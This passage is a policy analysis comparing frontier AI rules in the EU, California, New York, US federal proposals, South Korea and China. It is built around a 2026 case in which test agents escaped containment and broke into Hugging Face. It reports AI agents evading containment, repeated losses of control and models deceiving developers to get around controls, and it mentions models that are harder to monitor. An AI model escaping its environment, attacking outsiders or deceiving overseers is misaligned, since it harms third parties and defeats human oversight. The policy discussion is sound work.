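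Both companies first gave the Office documents voluntarily, but it judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin reports from Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Office also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

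The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, so an attack on an American company might not be enough to show systemic risk unless it also affected European users or showed that similar attacks could happen in Europe.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said, more cautiously, that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

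### Whether the Act covers a test before release

An investigation would have to overcome Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both break-ins happened during tests, so legal experts doubt that the Act applies. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

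The Commission could argue that the exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", and that the agents did reach the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI intended its test to stay inside one. It would be odd for the law to cover a careful trial with volunteers but not an accident with victims, though that is a better reason to amend the Act than to read the phrase as covering accidents.

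The wording of Article 55 helps the Commission more. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. The Commission's guidelines also treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life cycle. But a company could answer that development continues after release, so the word "development" would still have a purpose even if everything before release were exempt.

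The third argument depends on whether Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped. If it was, OpenAI was not testing it before release, and the exemption would cover at most the other model, provided that one was still unreleased.

The Code of Practice is clearer than the Act. Its signatories accept that they should manage systemic risk during development, with tests at set points and protection against theft. However, the full risk assessment and the Model Report are due only by release. Breaching the Code is not an offence in itself, so the Commission would still have to show that OpenAI had broken the Act.

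#### Models that never leave the company

A company might also use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. According to the Act's preamble, a model used only for internal processes does not count as being on the market if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If an unreleased model writes most of the code for the company's chatbot, it is arguably essential to a product. But on a broad reading of "essential", so is almost any tool the company's programmers use.

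The strongest argument for covering internal use is that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, as happened with Hugging Face. An internal model may also have fewer safeguards than a commercial one and more access to the company's computers. If the duties begin only at release, a company can postpone them by keeping its most capable model internal. The public then has less information about the model that may need the most attention.

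Companies have reasonable objections. Unfinished models often fail, and a regulator that demanded a full report on each failure would learn little and slow down research. Fines for accidents during testing might also lead companies to test less, or to disclose less when something goes wrong. The public knows about these break-ins largely because the companies disclosed them. Criminal law and private lawsuits can also address computer break-ins, though mostly after the damage is done.

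A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. Once a model reached a defined level of hacking ability, its developer would have to contain it, protect it against theft and report any escape, whether or not the developer planned to sell it. The developer's other research would remain exempt. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in without requiring a Model Report for every experiment.

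### About 40 people

Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In July, Stan said the unit had 36 staff.

If an evaluation took six people two months, a unit of 36 people doing nothing else could complete 36 evaluations a year. That is about one for each model that Epoch AI had listed above the compute threshold by mid-2025. But the same people also have to read Model Reports and incident reports, answer complaints and study the replies from more than 30 companies, so the Office has to choose which models to evaluate.

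The European Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who specialises in the safety and verification of AI systems, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission can also pay outside specialists, and its general questions and answers on the Act mention a tender for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents.

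Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, told POLITICO that enforcement is "not on the level" it should be, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). He thinks the Commission works too slowly for AI and has neglected the question of who pays for the harm. The newsletter also cites a *New York Times* investigation that attributes weak enforcement to tight budgets, too few staff and fears about European competitiveness.

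The Commission rejects this. "The AI Act is fully enforced," Regnier told journalists on 11 September, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Regnier added that providers should get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

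Regnier is right about the powers, but Voss has the stronger argument about their use so far. Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had sent requests for information but had not announced a formal investigation or a fine. This is not slow by the Commission's own standards. Its DSA case against Meta took about 18 months to produce any preliminary findings, and more than two and a half years for those on fraudulent advertisements. But developers replace their leading models much faster than that, so a decision might concern a model nobody uses any more. The delay is easier to defend in the Hugging Face case, where the law is uncertain and a court could overturn a hasty fine.

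More staff would help only if they could check what companies tell them. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, the Future Society and other groups warn that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results, and to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. Even a small unit could repeat a few tests from each company's Model Report without announcing which ones in advance. Companies would then have a reason to report all of their results accurately, much as auditing a few taxpayers gives the rest a reason to file accurate returns.

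## How the duties differ in the United States, South Korea and China

A company that adds one function to a model may have to publish a report in California, repeat a risk assessment in the EU and wait for officials in China. Governments impose duties on advanced models in four main ways:

- **Disclosure:** the company publishes how it manages risk and reports serious incidents, as in California and New York.
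- **Managed risk:** the company must assess and reduce the risks, as in the EU and South Korea.
- **Registration before launch:** the company assesses its service and files it with the regulator before the public can use it, as in China.
- **Approval before release:** the government decides whether a model is safe enough, as two proposals in the US Congress would require.

### California's published promises

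California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

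Company A's model, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, is too small for SB 53. Suppose, then, that A has grown into a large developer and trained a successor with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. For the successor, A must:

- publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects the weights, and then follow it
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of its risk assessments
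- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months unless A sets another reasonable schedule
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 covers a much narrower set of harms than the AI Act. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition would not cover a chatbot swinging an election, or missing drug warnings killing 60 patients in 60 hospitals.

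An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that the law sets no standards for the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make vague ones, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" testing than a promise of 1,000 hours of testing.

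The summaries on internal use are SB 53's most useful addition to what the EU requires. SB 53 expressly covers models that a company never sells, whereas companies can dispute whether the EU's AI Act does. The public cannot read the summaries, because they are exempt from California's public records law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's law as a way to gather evidence. Governments that regulate AI too early may entrench bad rules, and those that wait may leave people unprotected, so California lets companies design their own safeguards while officials check the companies' claims. The paper acknowledges that the state still needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents.

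### An attack below the reporting threshold

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed the gap in incident reporting. California officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to the weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
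- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

No deaths or injuries were reported at Hugging Face. One could argue that agents that escaped a closed environment had deceived their developer, but California would also have had to show that catastrophic risk was higher. In California, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only once someone is hurt, whereas signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must report it within five days.

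Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now thinks California should have adopted his broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, against unfair competition and public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled the tests. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes and learned of the attack only days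 later, when Hugging Face told it.

The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring, and that the July incident did not affect its customers' data. No court has yet ruled on either side's account.

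California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for every customer who received a misleading assurance. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

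The case shows why general laws remain useful, since they have no compute threshold and do not require 50 victims. But they apply mainly after harm has occurred, and OpenAI may not learn for years what a court considers adequate containment.

### New York's 72-hour deadline

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amendment on 27 March 2026 brought it closer to SB 53, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Like SB 53, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heavier duties only on developers with revenues over $500 million.

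New York's law differs from California's SB 53 mainly in two ways. First, large developers must register as companies with a new state office, which opened its online portal on 10 November, but they do not need permission for each model. Second, they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A developer that discovers an incident at noon on 4 January must report it to New York by noon on 7 January and to California by 19 January. The faster deadline helps only if the incident is reportable. New York's definition, like California's, depends largely on death, injury or very large losses, so it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either.

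Accounts of the fines under New York's RAISE Act differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a limit of $1 million per violation, while Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that repeat violations can cost $3 million. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois also takes effect in 2027.

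### Three federal proposals

The United States has no comparable federal law in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
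| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards before internal or public use |

The SAFE AI draft is the strictest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and let officials limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time A might have replaced its model more than once.

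None of the three bills is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as of mid-September, no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached a vote of the full House. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

The White House is acting without a new statute. Hashim and colleagues report that its task force on advanced AI has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They think the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach to releases into law.

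### Whether the government should approve models first

Approval before release makes most sense when a mistake would be irreversible, as with downloadable weights. It also takes the decision away from the company that profits from the launch. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups made this argument in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They pointed out that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

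Opponents doubt that any government knows enough to write the standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Coglianese and Crum argue for management-based regulation because of the same lack of knowledge. An approval office might also be slow. If each review took eight weeks and A changed its model every six, A would always have a change awaiting approval, sometimes one that fixed a security fault. Large companies could withstand the delay more easily than smaller rivals.

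Approval also works poorly for agents, because customers can add tools after approval. A licence could list the permitted tools, but then someone would have to check that thousands of customers complied. People might also monitor a model less carefully if they took approval to mean it was safe.

These objections are good reasons not to require approval for every model or update. They are weaker against a narrow rule for models that could help with mass-casualty weapons or escape their developers' control. For these models, a two-month delay is minor compared with the possible harm, and the regulator would still need skilled testers but would have to test only a few abilities.

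The burden of proof matters as much as the power to block a release. When a model's safety is uncertain, its release is delayed if the company must prove it safe, but can go ahead if officials must prove it dangerous. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

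### One federal law or many state laws

Supporters of a single federal law want it to override the states' rules. A model trained in California may run on computers in Virginia for a customer in New York, and reporting the same incident on several forms with different deadlines does not improve safety. If many more states adopt their own rules, complying with all of them could become expensive, especially for a developer just above the threshold.

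The groups behind the Senate letter reply that Congress should set a minimum and let states go further, because it might otherwise replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. States have also acted while Congress has not, and other governments can learn from their mistakes, such as California's high reporting threshold. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

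SB 53 includes a workable compromise that lets California accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal system is at least as strict. A company would then need to meet only one set of reporting requirements. The law also overrides new local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

### South Korea's duties and delayed fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of the largest AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. Developers must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties resemble the EU's but are far less detailed about tests, risk tiers and the decision to release.

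Under South Korea's decree, the duties apply only to systems that reach a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, use the most advanced technology, and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the act took effect, officials said that no model yet met all these conditions. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used five times the threshold compute, so the other conditions may exclude even models well above it.

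Other parts of the act apply to many more companies. Anyone who offers a product based on generative AI must tell users in advance that it uses generative AI and label its output. "High-impact" systems, in areas such as health care and energy, are subject to separate duties regardless of compute. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The ministry can fine a company for neglecting the safety duties only after ordering it to correct the problem and having that order ignored. The duties already apply, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none is likely before 22 January 2027. For a company of A's size, the fine is probably less than the cost of one serious evaluation, so the ministry will have to rely mostly on A's concern for its reputation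 and its access to the Korean market.

### China's assessment and filing rules

China regulates public AI services, whatever the size of the model behind them. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, these requirements cover nearly every public chatbot. A provider whose application uses another company's filed model can follow a simpler registration procedure.

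The process is called a filing, but it works much like approval, since officials can test the service and ask for changes before they accept it. The technical requirements published in 2024 give an idea of the assessment:

- The provider manually checks at least 4,000 samples of training data, of which at least 96 percent must be acceptable.
- It keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a test with 1,000 of them, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
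- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.

The last requirement is sensible because it discourages a company from passing the tests by making its model refuse everything. But the first category of forbidden content concerns "core socialist values" and includes threats to state power and national unity, so a model can fail by answering a political question truthfully. The tests also reveal much more about what a chatbot will write than about what an agent can do. For example, asking a model a thousand questions will not show whether it can break out of a closed network.

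Under China's 2018 rules, a provider must submit a new assessment before adding a function that significantly changes a service's power to influence or mobilise the public. Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for these labels, so a fake video may still carry a warning after someone reposts it on another site.

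China has also begun to address the dangers that concern California and the EU. In September 2025, a government-backed standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but gives as much attention to social stability, including lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots and the manipulation of public opinion. It proposes grading risks by how a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it is used. The last criterion would cover a small model used in every hospital, but companies do not have to follow the framework.

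### One new function in five places

Suppose that A's successor model already handles text, images and speech, and that A wants to let it control users' computers and buy things for them from 1 March 2027. A offers the model to the public in all five places. On the rules now in force or due to start by then, A would have to do the following:

| Place | Before 1 March | Afterwards | First report of a serious incident |
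|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Reassess the systemic risks and update the Model Report | Monitor use, and normally update the report every six months | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California | Publish a transparency report if the change is substantial | Follow its framework and send summaries on internal use, normally every three months | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
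| New York | Register by 1 January, and publish a transparency report if the change is substantial | Follow its published framework | Within 72 hours |
| South Korea | Tell users that the product uses generative AI. Assess and reduce risks if the system meets all the conditions | Monitor incidents and send results to the ministry | The act sets no deadline |
| China | Submit a new security assessment if the function significantly changes the service's public influence, and update the filing | Label output, and stop and correct illegal content | Within four hours for a serious cybersecurity incident |

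No federal statute in the United States would add to this list unless Congress passed one first. Under the MONITOR Act, A would need approval to release a new advanced model, and the final wording would determine whether computer control made the successor "new". California leaves a similar question partly to the company, because A's own framework must explain when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A could therefore reassess the function thoroughly under EU rules without publishing anything about it under California's.

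Far fewer duties would apply to the original model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It would still need the EU assessment and the Chinese filing, and Korean users would have to be told that they were dealing with AI. Neither American state would require anything.

### Harms that only some of the rules catch

If only A's own programmers use a powerful model, California's summaries may be the only regular official notice of the risk. China's rules on generative services do not apply unless the model is offered to the public, and the AI Act may not either. Disclosure also lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did, as California is now trying to do with OpenAI under older laws. Disclosure does much less to stop a company that accurately describes a dangerous plan and then carries it out.

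The EU's rules cover smaller harms than California's SB 53. If A's successor contributes to one patient's death, A must report it to the AI Office. California requires a report only if the death results from a loss of control, stolen weights or one of the catastrophic scenarios. The EU also requires A to examine mass manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out, and to act on the risks it finds.

China's system covers a start-up whose chatbot gives millions of people fraudulent investment advice, even if the model behind it is too small to meet the compute thresholds used elsewhere. But the same officials can keep a harmless chatbot off the market because of what it says about the government. Any country that adopts approval before release would need courts or other limits to prevent this.

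Requiring approval from an independent government tester would help most when a company has honestly misjudged its own model. Company A might publish its framework, follow it and report on time, yet fail to notice that computer control lets the model copy its weights to another machine. A second team could find the problem before customers did. The EU's requirement for outside evaluators offers some of this protection, but Company A chooses the evaluators and makes the final decision.

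None of these systems would normally cover the small model that writes discharge letters in every hospital. Even China's rules would not normally apply to a tool that only hospital staff use.
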